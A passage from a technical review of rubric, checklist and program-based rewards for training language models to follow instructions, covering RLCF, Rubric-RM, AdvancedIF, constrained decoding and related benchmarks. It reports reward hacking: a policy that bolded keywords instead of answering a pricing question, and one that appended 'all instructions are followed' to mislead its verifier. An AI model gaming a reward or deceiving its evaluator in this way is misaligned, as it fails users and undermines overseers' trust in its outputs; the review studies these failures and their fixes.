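The run with direct checklists is the hardest to fit with a simple reading of the results. Training on these checklists worked as well as training on the failure-based ones on InFoBench, but it lowered the strict IFEval score to 69.5, about as far as ArmoRM did and 17 prompts below RLCF.

This is odd, because a format rule is the easiest thing to copy from a prompt into a checklist. Viswanathan and colleagues offer two explanations. The failure-based checklists may be more detailed and objective. Or the policy, which has already had instruction training, may gain little from criteria that repeat the prompt's requirements and more from criteria that add something new.

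Another possible explanation is that the direct method puts several requirements in one item. The researchers manually scored its checklists at 68 for atomicity (one aspect of quality per item), compared with 90 for the failure-based ones. If an item asks for "three clear bullets without commas", the judge could pass a response that contains a comma because its bullets are clear, and no program can check the item exactly. However, GPT-4o scored both kinds of checklist at about 99 for atomicity, so this explanation is shaky too. Random variation between runs may also account for some of the 17 prompts.

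Whatever the cause, having a checklist was not enough to keep the policy's format discipline. It took a particular way of writing one.

#### Which reward models lost

The paper's title makes a claim about reward models in general, but the paper tests two models from 2024. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, released the same month as the preprint, is far better at precise instructions than the Skywork model that Viswanathan and colleagues used, and has little of that model's formatting bias. A policy trained with the newer model might well keep its strict IFEval score. The experiment shows that checklists beat two well-regarded scalar models on some constraints, but not whether they would beat a scalar model with better training data.

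### A less accurate reward that trains a better policy

RLCF's reward is worse than Skywork's at picking the better answer in RewardBench. It gets 80.7% of the difficult chat pairs right, compared with 89.9% for Skywork, and it also trails in reasoning (88.5% to 98.1%) and safety (71.4% to 93.0%). Yet the model trained with RLCF follows constraints better than the one trained on Skywork's reward. Viswanathan and colleagues point out that this matches what Malik and colleagues found with PPO.

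The filter on training pairs could cause this. Imagine two reward sources that each label 100 pairs and keep the 40 with the largest score gaps. The first labels 90 pairs correctly, but its ten mistakes all have large gaps, so only 30 of the 40 labels it keeps are correct. The second labels 80 pairs correctly, but 18 of its 20 mistakes have small gaps and are filtered out, so 38 of its 40 labels are correct. The policy then gets much cleaner data from the less accurate source. Pairs like the "dense" example would make Skywork resemble the first source. Viswanathan and colleagues don't report accuracy on the pairs they kept, so this remains a guess. The policies got much worse when the researchers discarded 90% of the pairs, so stricter filtering isn't a remedy.

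Another possible explanation is that the tests measure different things. RewardBench includes safety and reasoning pairs that are unrelated to FollowBench, and its chat pairs test whether a reward model can pick the better answer overall. AlpacaEval also compares overall answer quality, but between policies, and on that test the more accurate reward model did train the better policy. Skywork's win rate is 44.8% and RLCF's is 36.2%. Controlling for length narrows the gap to 41.5% against 37.1%, so longer answers can't fully explain it. On Arena-Hard, the two score nearly the same.

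In this experiment, Skywork was more useful for developers who want general appeal, and RLCF for those who want constraints followed. RLCF also scored poorly on safety. A checklist drawn from a harmful request would mostly list what a helpful answer to it should contain, and Viswanathan and colleagues say that RLCF is no substitute for safety training.

### Rubric-RM as the reward source

The policy that Liu and colleagues trained with Rubric-RM is evidence that rubrics can improve instruction following without lowering general quality, despite what the AlpacaEval result might suggest. It has the highest strict IFEval score in the table, and it wins 47.0% of AlpacaEval comparisons, slightly more than the Skywork policy. With length controlled, the two are nearly level (41.3% and 41.5%). Its Arena-Hard win rate is 52.9% without style control and 53.1% with it, while the Skywork policy drops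 to 50.3% and the RLCF policy to 48.4% when style is controlled. The Rubric-RM policy's wins therefore don't appear to come from length or formatting.

Rubric-RM also beats RLCF on two tests that Viswanathan and colleagues didn't use. It scores 30.3 against 28.2 on IFBench. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, it scores 53.6 against RLCF's 50.5, and the starting model scores 48.7. The differences are smaller on HealthBench, where DPO with Rubric-RM raised the score from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.7 for RM-R1-7B and 22.5 for ArmoRM.

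These comparisons are less controlled than the ones within the RLCF paper. Liu and colleagues copied most of the baseline scores, so different teams trained and evaluated the policies. Rubric-RM was also trained on tens of thousands of preference pairs, probably including the pairs that programs had labelled for obeying format rules, whereas the judge in RLCF had no special training. That training alone could explain a lead of seven prompts on strict IFEval, even if the form of the rubric made no difference.

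### Cost and reach

Scoring the RLCF pairs took about 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with roughly three hours for the DPO training that followed. If a checklist has five items, two answers to each of 130,000 prompts need

$$130{,}000 \times 2 \times 5 \times 25 = 32.5 \text{ million}$$

judge scores. A scalar model would need 260,000. Cutting the samples from 25 to 5 reduced the time to 40 hours and made little difference on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench the gains became less consistent, with clear losses on content and situation constraints. These are the demands where a verdict takes the most judgement, and content is where RLCF had most to offer.

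The benefit also depends on the starting model. When Viswanathan and colleagues applied RLCF to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction training, its FollowBench score rose from 38.8% to 51.7%. Ordinary supervised training on WildChat conversations raised it to 55.8%. In the conference version of the paper, they report that RLCF also improves two instruction-tuned models from other families, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct. For these two models, the training is off-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it didn't write.

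All these runs train the policy offline with DPO. Online training with GRPO would give the policy many more chances to find answers that satisfy a checklist without doing what the prompt asked. The overview-style answers suggest that such answers aren't hard to find.

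## Programs that check formats: what code adds to a rubric

Language models that act as judges sometimes miscount, but a program doesn't. For the summary in exactly three bullet points without commas, two lines of Python settle both format rules:

```python
bullets = [line for line in answer.splitlines() if line.startswith("- ")]
passes = len(bullets) == 3 and "," not in answer
```

Code that checks a format returns the same result every time, takes almost no compute, and isn't affected by the quality of the prose. A judge still has to assess the request's other requirements.

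Code that checks formats goes wrong mainly in how it defines terms like "bullet" and "paragraph". This version misses bullets that start with "•" or a number, ignores indented sub-bullets, and accepts a chatty introduction above the list. It would also pass three lines reading "- yes". Paragraphs are harder to define, because a heading or a list item may or may not count as one. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* by putting the definition in the prompt. One of their constraints asks for two paragraphs and specifies that only a double line break counts as a paragraph break. People who ask a chatbot for two paragraphs rarely define the term, so whoever writes the checker has to guess what they mean.

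If a language model writes the checkers, the code may also be wrong. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) run each generated checker once and have the model rewrite it up to three times if it fails. This catches code that crashes, but not code that counts the wrong thing. Even correct code may check only part of what the prompt requires. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the program gave full marks to the garbled translation of "Hello how are you doing?", presumably because it only checked whether the text was in Spanish.

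### Training on programmatic checks alone

Pyatkin and colleagues trained policies with GRPO, with programs as the only source of reward. They added up to five or six constraints to each ordinary request, drawn from the 25 types in IFEval and 29 new types of their own. The reward was a weighted sum over the constraints that the answer met. To test whether the skill carries over, they built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 constraint types that don't appear in the training data.

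| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO version) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

These are large gains, and the IFBench results show that the policies generalized beyond the constraints they were trained on. Such training may work partly because the policies could already follow many of these rules some of the time, which gave GRPO compliant answers to reinforce. *VerIF* (2025) reports that two models' success rates on IFEval rose by more than 20% when they had 64 attempts at each prompt instead of one.

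The transfer is still limited, since all three trained models fail more than half of IFBench. The Tülu model's accuracy rose from 35.2% to 64.3% on IFBench's format constraints, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on its counting constraints. Models also did worse on familiar constraints when the numbers fell outside the training range. For example, a policy that Pyatkin and colleagues trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did consistently worse than policies whose training range included the test range. Training on a range wider than the test range worked as well as training on the same range, and often better.

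#### Comparison with judged rubrics

Several of the rubric experiments also started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Programs raised its IFEval score by 14.4 points. GRPO with Rubric-ARM raised its strict per-prompt score by 3.7 points, and checklist feedback with DPO (RLCF) raised it by 0.1 points.

Most of this gap probably comes from the training prompts. Every prompt in the programmatic runs had at least one checkable constraint, and many of these constraints were of the same types as those in IFEval. The rubric experiments used more ordinary requests, which include such constraints less often. A judge-based reward might do much better with the prompts from the programmatic runs.

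The training algorithm matters too. Pyatkin and colleagues compared GRPO and DPO using the same prompts and checkers. Starting from the Tülu model, which scored 81.1 on IFEval, GRPO reached 89.7, while DPO fell to 79.7 even though programs supplied the labels. The flat result for RLCF may therefore have more to do with DPO than with the checklist. The comparison isn't exact, because the DPO pairs in Pyatkin and colleagues' study came from five other models, whereas RLCF used the policy's own answers.

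#### What the programs don't reward

The trained Tülu model got much worse at answering general requests. Its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 33.5% to 21.3%, although its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only a point or two. One prompt was a question about how far a flower shop should cut its price to maximise profit, with instructions to write at least 972 words, include certain keywords and highlight six sections. The model just repeated the keywords in bold, which is enough to satisfy programs that count words, keywords and highlights but doesn't answer the question.

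This is reward hacking without a single wrong verdict. The programs check what they are supposed to check, but the reward leaves out the question the user asked. To put it back, Pyatkin and colleagues added a scalar reward model. If V is the reward from the programs and S the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

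The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. An answer that fails every check can't earn the bonus, even if it is well written.

With this reward, the AlpacaEval win rate recovered to 31.6%, and the IFEval score was still 86.1. The researchers describe the loss in instruction following as slight, but the IFBench score was only 30, so about three quarters of the gain on unfamiliar constraints was lost. Shorter training may explain some of that loss, since these figures come from step 1,100 and a typical run lasted about 2,000 steps. The scalar model helped by judging general quality, while the programs checked the formats.

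### Combining programs with a judged rubric

RLCF combines programs with a judge, and Viswanathan and colleagues tested each alone by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with only one of them. The table shows hard satisfaction rates on FollowBench:

| Reward | Format | Style | Situation | Content | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 | 71.4 |
| Programs only | 62.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 59.2 | 73.6 |
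| Judge only | 68.7 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 55.2 | 73.8 |
| Both | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 | 75.3 |

Unexpectedly, adding programs to the judge lowered the score on format constraints, which programs can check, and raised it on content constraints, which they mostly can't.

Chance could explain much of this. The differences are only about seven format instructions and 14 content instructions, and each reward has only one trained policy. FollowBench also uses a language model to judge most open-ended tasks, so a policy trained only on a judge's format ratings might have an advantage.

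Programs could produce a real gain on content. A program that searches for the word "inflation" can catch an answer that ignores a request to discuss it. Programs also affect which pairs enter the training data, because RLCF keeps the pairs that differ most on a single item, and a program's result can widen that gap by up to 50 points. But when the researchers started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, removing the programs raised the average FollowBench score from 51.7% to 55.3%. The ablation therefore doesn't establish that programs help with content or that they hurt formats. IFEval would be a better test of whether they hurt formats, because programs do all the scoring there.

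#### Writing the checks in advance

Weng and colleagues ran a cleaner test of what programs add. Before the policy writes any answers, GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model extracts the explicit constraints and turns them into code. During training, a judge marks each rubric criterion and separately gives the whole answer an overall score. The reward combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

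$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

Here, s_r is the rubric score, s_c is the share of programmatic checks that the answer passes, and s_g is the overall score. The weight α falls from 1 to 0 during training. If a prompt has no usable checks, the formula leaves out s_c.

In the first example, the better-written summary contained a comma but beat the compliant one by 0.8 to 0.7 on the rubric. The better-written summary passes one of its two format checks, and the compliant one passes both. If their overall scores are 0.9 and 0.7, their rewards at the start of training are (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 ≈ 0.73 and (0.7 + 1 + 0.7)/3 = 0.80. The compliant summary now gets the higher reward, and the gap widens by the end of training, when α is 0 and the rewards are 0.65 and 0.85. The programs change the result partly because they are accurate and partly because they give strict formats much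 more weight.

To separate the effects of the parts, the researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the same prompts with different rewards, using GSPO, a method closely related to GRPO. IFEval and IFBench scores are strict prompt-level accuracy, and WritingBench measures general writing quality.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 |
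| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and programs | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 |

Training with Skywork, one of the better scalar models on precise instructions, improved the policy's writing as much as training with the rubric did, but barely changed its IFEval score. The rubric raised IFEval by 7.6 points, but the judge that applied it raised IFEval by 7.5 points when it gave only an overall score. The advantage over Skywork on strict formats therefore seems to come from the judge, which is a larger and more recent model, rather than from the rubric. The rubric clearly beat the overall score on WritingBench, by 57.9 to 53.2.

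Adding programs raised IFEval scores by another 3.5 points and IFBench scores by 2 points, without harming the writing. The standard deviations over three runs are at most about a point, but the runs seem to be repeated evaluations of one trained policy, so they don't show how much the scores would differ after a second training run.

Programs also improved the reward's accuracy on the precise-instruction subset of RewardBench 2, by 3 to 5 points with a strong judge and 10 to 12 with a weaker one. The best combination scored 71.0%. Programs can check every constraint in that subset, so a complete set of correct checkers should score far higher. The generated programs probably miss many constraints because the extraction step only allows common types, such as word counts, keywords and opening phrases.

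Weng and colleagues also scored 16 answers to each of 100 prompts ten times. The top-ranked answer passed all the checks 48.0% of the time without programs and 69.5% of the time with them. Part of that improvement is automatic, because the checks used to measure success also make up a third of the reward. Adding programs also reduced the share of answers whose advantage changed sign between scorings from 18.6% to 11.8%. This result is more relevant to training, because a policy gets a confusing signal if one scoring reinforces an answer and the next discourages it.

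The full reward improved larger policies too. Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 85.4 to 87.5 on IFEval and from 30.6 to 38.5 on Arena-Hard v2. Rubicon-Preview, which another group trained from the same model using rubrics, scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard v2 (39.2) but fell to 82.7 on IFEval. The two policies had different training data, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the pattern that judged rubrics alone do not reliably maintain strict formats.

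#### Extracting a value before checking it

Code and a judge can also share the work on a single criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) does this for policies that answer questions about images. If a criterion concerns the time on a clock, a language model extracts the time stated in the answer, and a program compares it with the correct time. The extractor doesn't see the correct time or the image, which makes it harder to fill in a value the policy never gave. The method also excludes criteria where the model would return "true" or "false" and the program would merely check for "true", because the model would then be doing all the judging.

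The same language model judges the criteria that code can't check. Yu and colleagues trained it by rewarding valid output and matches with the extracted values and verdicts that several stronger models had agreed on. Its accuracy on individual criteria rose from 71.7% to 95.0%. Simple imitation of those labels reached 94.3%, so most of the gain came from learning to follow them, whatever the training method. Because the labels came from models, the 95.0% measures agreement with those models rather than with people.

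Programs made the reward somewhat harder to fool. The researchers wrote 250 answers designed to exploit the scoring model, and another 250 that reasoned about the question but never gave a final answer. Adding the program reduced the rate of wrongly given credit from 21.2% to 18.0% on the first set and from 15.1% to 11.5% on the second. These differences are modest for samples of this size. On the answers designed to exploit the model, criteria that relied on the model to extract a value had a higher error rate (21.4%) than those it judged directly (13.7%). The two groups contain different criteria, but exact comparison gives little protection if the model extracts the wrong value.

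Policies trained with this reward scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 visual benchmarks than policies trained only on checks of the final answer. None of these benchmarks focuses on format instructions. Yu and colleagues didn't test it, but the same division of labour might also work for those instructions. A model could list the items it identifies as bullets, and a program could count them, which would avoid some of the problems with "•" and chatty introductions.

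### Constrained decoding

Developers can also prevent format errors instead of penalising them. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. In constrained decoding, software compares the possible next tokens with a grammar or schema, sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the new probability of an allowed token as

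$$P_C(s_t) = \frac{P(s_t)}{Z_t}$$

where P(s_t) is its original probability and Z_t is the total probability of all the allowed tokens at that step.

A short pattern covers both format rules in the summary request:

```text
(- [^,\n]+\n){3}
```

Suppose a pattern requires three bullets, each made of a hyphen, a space and some text without commas or line breaks. If software enforces this pattern and the model finishes before its length limit, the output always has three bullets and no commas. The model doesn't need to learn the rule, but someone has to write the pattern. Writing one is practical for software that always expects the same JSON fields, but less so for a chatbot whose users may ask for a new format in every message.

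Some checkable rules are also awkward to express this way. A pattern that enforces "never repeat a word" would have to keep track of every word used so far. No grammar can require a summary to be accurate. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise notes that a schema fixes the shape of an output but not its intent.

#### Effects on content

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't lower the chance of a correct answer under certain conditions. Let Y* be the correct answer, and suppose it satisfies the constraint. Its probability with masking is

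$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(Y^*)$$

because every Z_t on the way to Y* is at most 1. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.35 and starts with a hyphen, but 30% of the time the model would start with "Sure". Blocking "Sure" raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.35/0.7 = 0.5.

The proof assumes the same prompt and the same preceding reasoning in both cases. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, so the mask only removes answers that would have failed anyway. That rule makes sense for a JSON field, but the proof is less informative about a summary, where many answers comply and some are much better than others.

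Masking, which blocks forbidden characters as the model writes, can favour worse outputs among those that meet the constraint. Suppose a summary must contain no commas, and a model starts in a detailed style 90% of the time and then uses a comma in nine out of ten cases. Otherwise it starts in a terse style and never uses one. If a developer discarded every summary with a comma and tried again, the accepted summaries would be split about evenly between the two styles, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. With masking, 90% of the summaries are still detailed, and most of those contain a sentence built around a comma that the software blocked.

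Recent tests differ on how much masking reduces accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tested models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and on puzzles about the last letters of names. With the same prompt and output format, models were at least as accurate with masking as without it. In one test, Qwen3-8B reasoned freely, then a second model extracted its answer. Masking during extraction raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4%. They attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to differences in prompts and formats.

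Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found large accuracy losses in smaller models. Across three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, a strict schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%, although one of the three models improved. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned requests into calendar entries. All its outputs were valid with or without the schema, but enforcing the schema reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. In one case, the model turned a request for a 30-minute meeting into a valid entry for 180 minutes.

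The calendar result is hard to explain by masking alone. If the model's free outputs had all satisfied the enforced grammar, Z_t would have been close to 1 throughout and the mask would have changed almost nothing. Most likely, the enforced grammar was stricter than the validity check, perhaps about spacing or field order, or the two runs differed in some other way. Of the 104 wrong entries, 102 had only the duration wrong, which looks more like a problem specific to this model and schema than a general loss of ability.

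*Inference for Reasoning Models* separates the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it. Asking changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b (a noisy measurement), and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. So a developer can't assume that a result for one model holds for another, even one of similar size.

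Ray recommends letting the model solve the task in free text and applying the constraint only when it formats the answer. This is easy for a calendar entry, because a program can copy the values into the required fields unchanged. A three-bullet summary is harder. If the draft has four bullets, something has to be cut or merged, and deciding what to lose takes judgement that a grammar can't supply.

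## AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints: expert rubrics and how criteria become one reward

Programs and grammars can enforce a bullet count, but many requests take judgement to check. One option is to pay experts to write the criteria. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that Meta built this way, with 1,645 prompts and a rubric for each. It also presents a training method, rubric-based instruction-following learning (RIFL).

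The experts came from Surge AI, a company that sells human-written data to AI developers. Whoever wrote a prompt also wrote the first draft of its rubric, which made errors about what the prompt required less likely. AdvancedIF includes only prompts on which a model had failed to follow an instruction. It has 402 single requests with at least six instructions each, 736 longer conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and 507 conversations with a system prompt. Their rubrics average 7.4, 6.1 and 9.8 criteria, respectively.

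An answer passes only if OpenAI's o3-mini marks every criterion as met. The best model in the paper, GPT-5, passed 77.9% of the time in late 2025.

### How RIFL works

Writing a rubric by hand for every training prompt would be expensive, so He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, on several thousand expert-written rubrics and used it to generate the rest. On prompts it hadn't seen, its F1 score against the experts' criteria was 0.790, up from 0.639 before training. If it omits and adds criteria about equally often, its rubrics miss about a fifth of the experts' criteria, and about a fifth of the criteria it writes don't match any of the experts'.

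The verifier is a second copy of Llama 4 Maverick. It was first trained to imitate experts' written verdicts on about 5,000 prompts. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, where the reward was the share of criteria on which it agreed with the expert. Its average F1 against human verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second. o3-mini, the judge used for every AdvancedIF score, reached 0.723, so the trained verifier is about as good by this measure. Average F1 doesn't show how many violations either model misses.

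The policy is a third copy of the same model, trained with an all-or-nothing reward. In early runs, it learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the verifier. He and colleagues therefore added two criteria to every rubric: the answer must contain no odd artefacts, such as long self-evaluations, and its last sentence must be complete.

One test prompt asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class. With the two criteria, the policy wrote five jokes and stopped. Without them, it followed each joke with a note on the requirements the joke met, then revised one joke and printed the whole set again and again.

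Training the verifier also helped. With the untrained model as verifier, the policy wrote an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party and then kept rewriting it to get the number of exclamation marks right. With the trained verifier, it wrote the invitation only once, but used ten exclamation marks when the prompt allowed five. He et al. say the two added criteria fully solved the problem of self-praise, but they give only one example of each fix and don't report how often the problem occurred.

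RIFL raised the policy's AdvancedIF score from 51.4% to 58.1%, with the largest gain (9.1 points) on system prompts. On MultiChallenge, a public test of long conversations, the score rose from 37.4 to 40.3. The IFEval score barely changed, from 89.9 to 90.0. He and colleagues reasonably call IFEval saturated, but they still have no measured benefit from RIFL on the strict formats that programs check. They also compare RIFL only with the untrained policy, not with one trained on the same prompts using a scalar reward model. The results therefore show that rubric training improves the policy, but not whether it improves it more than training with a scalar reward model would.

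### Averages and all-or-nothing rewards

One of the verifier's training examples is a list of hikes in the Ozarks with a seven-item rubric. The headings had to be bold, italic and underlined, but in the answer they were only bold. The answer met the other six criteria, so a plain average gives it 6/7, or 0.86. An answer with perfect headings but with the walking times in the wrong format and the hikes in the wrong order would get 5/7, or 0.71. Training on the average would favour the answer with the wrong headings, the same trade-off people blame on scalar reward models.

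An all-or-nothing reward removes the trade-off by giving both answers 0, but it can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. Suppose an answer meets each of n criteria with probability p, independently. It then earns the reward with probability P, and a group of G answers teaches the policy something under GRPO only if some of them earn the reward and others don't:

$$P = p^n, \qquad \Pr(\text{signal}) = 1 - P^G - (1-P)^G$$

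For seven criteria and groups of eight answers, this gives:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Answers with full reward | Groups where no answer earns it | Groups that give a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 80% | 20% |
| 80% | 21% | 15% | 85% |
| 90% | 48% | 1% | 99% |
| 99% | 93% | 0% | 43% |

The low figure in the last row comes from groups in which all eight answers are perfect, and averaging the criteria would give no signal there either. All-or-nothing rewards are mainly a disadvantage when the model is weak.

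In practice, though, failures cluster. Before any training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct met 79.2% of the individual criteria in AdvancedIF, according to *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026). If failures were independent, it would have fully complied with fewer than a fifth of the prompts, but it did so with 44.3%. Clustering helps training when the failures are concentrated in some of the answers to a prompt, rather than in some of the prompts. If they are concentrated in some of the prompts, all eight answers to a hard prompt get no reward and all eight answers to an easy one get the full reward.

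All-or-nothing rewards have done rather well. He et al. trained the same policy with three rewards and got AdvancedIF scores of 58.1% with all-or-nothing, 53.6% with the average, and 55.7% with a half-and-half mixture. They suggest that the all-or-nothing reward makes the policy aim for every criterion, and that the average may add more verifier noise. AdvancedIF counts only perfect answers, which also favors the all-or-nothing reward. The mixture has a further weakness under GRPO. When no answer in a group is perfect, the mixed reward is half the average, and GRPO's scaling cancels the half, so the policy gets the same signal as from the average alone.

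*Rubrics to Tokens* compared all-or-nothing and average rewards on three smaller policies and four benchmarks, and all-or-nothing won nine of the 12 comparisons. It raised Llama3.2-3B-Instruct's IFEval score from 70.6% to 76.2%, even though that policy was the weakest on IFBench and should have suffered most from sparse rewards. With the average, the score fell to 68.2% after training became unstable. The paper attributes the drop to ambiguity, since two answers can earn the same average by meeting different criteria. That is plausible, but a single unstable run could have other causes.

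### Weights, penalties and gates

A developer who wants to keep partial credit can give format rules more weight. Let the heading rule in the hiking rubric have weight w and the other six criteria weight 1 each. An answer that breaks only the heading rule loses w points, and one that follows it but fails k other criteria loses k. The answer with the right headings scores higher only if w is greater than k. For it to always score higher, w has to exceed 6, which gives the heading rule more than half of the total weight.

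A gate gives the same guarantee without a large weight. The reward is 0 if the answer breaks the chosen rule, and otherwise the average over the remaining criteria. The answer with the wrong headings then gets 0, and the other answer gets 4/6, or 0.67. Gated rewards are also less sparse than all-or-nothing rewards. If two of seven criteria are gates and the policy meets each criterion 60% of the time, 36% of answers pass both gates. All eight answers in a group then fail only about 3% of the time, compared with 80% under an all-or-nothing reward.

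The drawback is that a near miss gets no more reward than gibberish, and a gate that wrongly flags a violation removes a good answer's entire reward. Gates therefore suit rules that a program can check reliably.

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, define a reward that can work almost like a gate. It has separate terms for required, bonus and penalty criteria:

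$$r = \bar{s}_{\text{req}} + \alpha\, \bar{s}_{\text{bonus}} - \beta\,(1 - \bar{s}_{\text{pen}})$$

Each s̄ is the share of that group's criteria that the answer meets, and a term drops out if its group is empty. Suppose the heading rule is the only penalty criterion and the other six are required. With β = 1, the answer with the wrong headings gets 1 − 1 = 0 and the other answer gets 0.67. With β = 0.2, the scores are 0.80 and 0.67, so the answer with the wrong headings wins again. But when Mehta and colleagues trained a policy to follow instructions, they made every criterion required and set α and β to 0, which turns the formula back into a plain average. Their results therefore don't show whether penalties help enforce formats.

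### Credit for individual tokens

All these rewards give one number to a whole answer, so GRPO reinforces a forbidden comma along with the good prose around it. *Rubrics to Tokens* separates them with a small extra model that estimates how relevant each token is to each constraint, on a scale from 0 to 1. The token's reward for a constraint is this relevance score, made negative if the answer doesn't meet the constraint. The algorithm standardises these rewards within the answer, averages them over the constraints, and adds half of the result to the answer's usual GRPO advantage.

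For example, an answer might have 101 tokens, one of which is a forbidden comma. The extra model gives the comma a relevance of 1 and every other token 0. After standardisation, the comma's score is −10 and every other token's is +0.1. If the prompt has seven constraints and the other six single out no particular tokens, the comma's average score is −1.43, which is then halved to −0.71. If the answer is also better than most of its group, with an advantage of +0.5, adding that advantage gives the comma −0.21 and the other tokens about +0.51. Training then pushes the policy toward similar answers without the comma.

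This works less well when no single token is responsible for the failure. If the whole answer should be in capitals, every token is about equally relevant and standardisation cancels the signal. In one of the paper's examples, an answer had to start with "My Answer:" but started with "Answer:", and the extra model found hardly any relevant tokens. Missing content and answers that are too short probably cause the same difficulty.

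The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the answer met every constraint. During training, a program checked the constraints that code can verify, and DeepSeek-V3 judged the rest.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: IFEval | Qwen3-4B: AdvancedIF | Qwen2.5-7B: IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B: AdvancedIF | Llama3.2-3B: IFEval | Llama3.2-3B: AdvancedIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 83.4 | 44.3 | 69.7 | 29.5 | 70.6 | 33.4 |
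| Average | 84.3 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 30.9 | 68.2 | 36.3 |
| All-or-nothing | 83.0 | 47.3 | 79.7 | 32.1 | 76.2 | 35.3 |
| Average with token credit | 85.0 | 48.4 | 81.2 | 33.7 | 74.5 | 37.6 |
| All-or-nothing with token credit | 85.2 | 47.5 | 82.3 | 32.5 | 79.5 | 38.0 |

Token credit improved every pair of scores, though sometimes by very little. It also kept training stable for Llama3.2-3B with the average reward. Random token weights lowered Qwen3-4B's IFEval score to 70.4%, far below its starting point, so it matters which tokens get the credit. The extra model added 8.5% to the computing time.

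### Training by capability

A policy can also fail the same kind of criterion on many prompts, a pattern that the reward for a single answer can't reveal. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups the criteria for science questions into six shared capabilities, such as explaining mechanisms and comparing alternatives. Before each update, the policy answers every question in the batch four times, and the algorithm finds the capability with the largest shortfall on each question.

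If the policy rarely shows that capability, the algorithm generates half of the training answers by shifting the policy's token probabilities towards those it would have if the prompt described the missing capability. The policy then learns from these answers as responses to the original question, with weights that correct for the shift. The algorithm can also give extra credit to answers that are better on the weak capability than on the criteria in general. It stops shifting the probabilities once the shortfall is small enough.

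Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B policy on 2,460 science questions. It scored 71.9 on ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics, compared with 69.4 for ordinary rubric training and 64.5 before training. On questions from RubricHub, the source of the training data, it beat ordinary rubric training by only 0.08 points. The method uses four diagnostic answers per question in addition to the eight used for training, so part of the gain may come from the extra compute.

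The ablations are puzzling. On 128 development questions, the full method scored 55.4 and ordinary rubric training scored 54.3. Removing either the guided answers or the extra credit lowered the score to about 48, well below ordinary training. Perhaps the two parts only work together, or results vary a lot between runs. None of the tests focuses on formats. A capability such as "keeps to a stated length" would fit the method, but we don't know whether the policy would learn it faster.

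### ComplexConstraints

Surge AI, which supplied the data for AdvancedIF, has also published its own dataset, ComplexConstraints. It has 75 public test prompts with 1,559 criteria in total, and 1,000 separate training prompts. Each prompt has 10 to 40 expert-written criteria. Typical tasks are business letters and staff schedules with rules that depend on each other. Surge AI sells this kind of data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that expert rubrics work.

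Mehta and colleagues attribute the rubrics' quality to four design decisions. The first is "maximum viable atomicity", which means each criterion should test the smallest unit that is still meaningful. For a staff schedule, "gives the Tuesday shift to someone who is free" is such a unit. Splitting it into "names a person" and "mentions Tuesday" would give credit to a wrong schedule.

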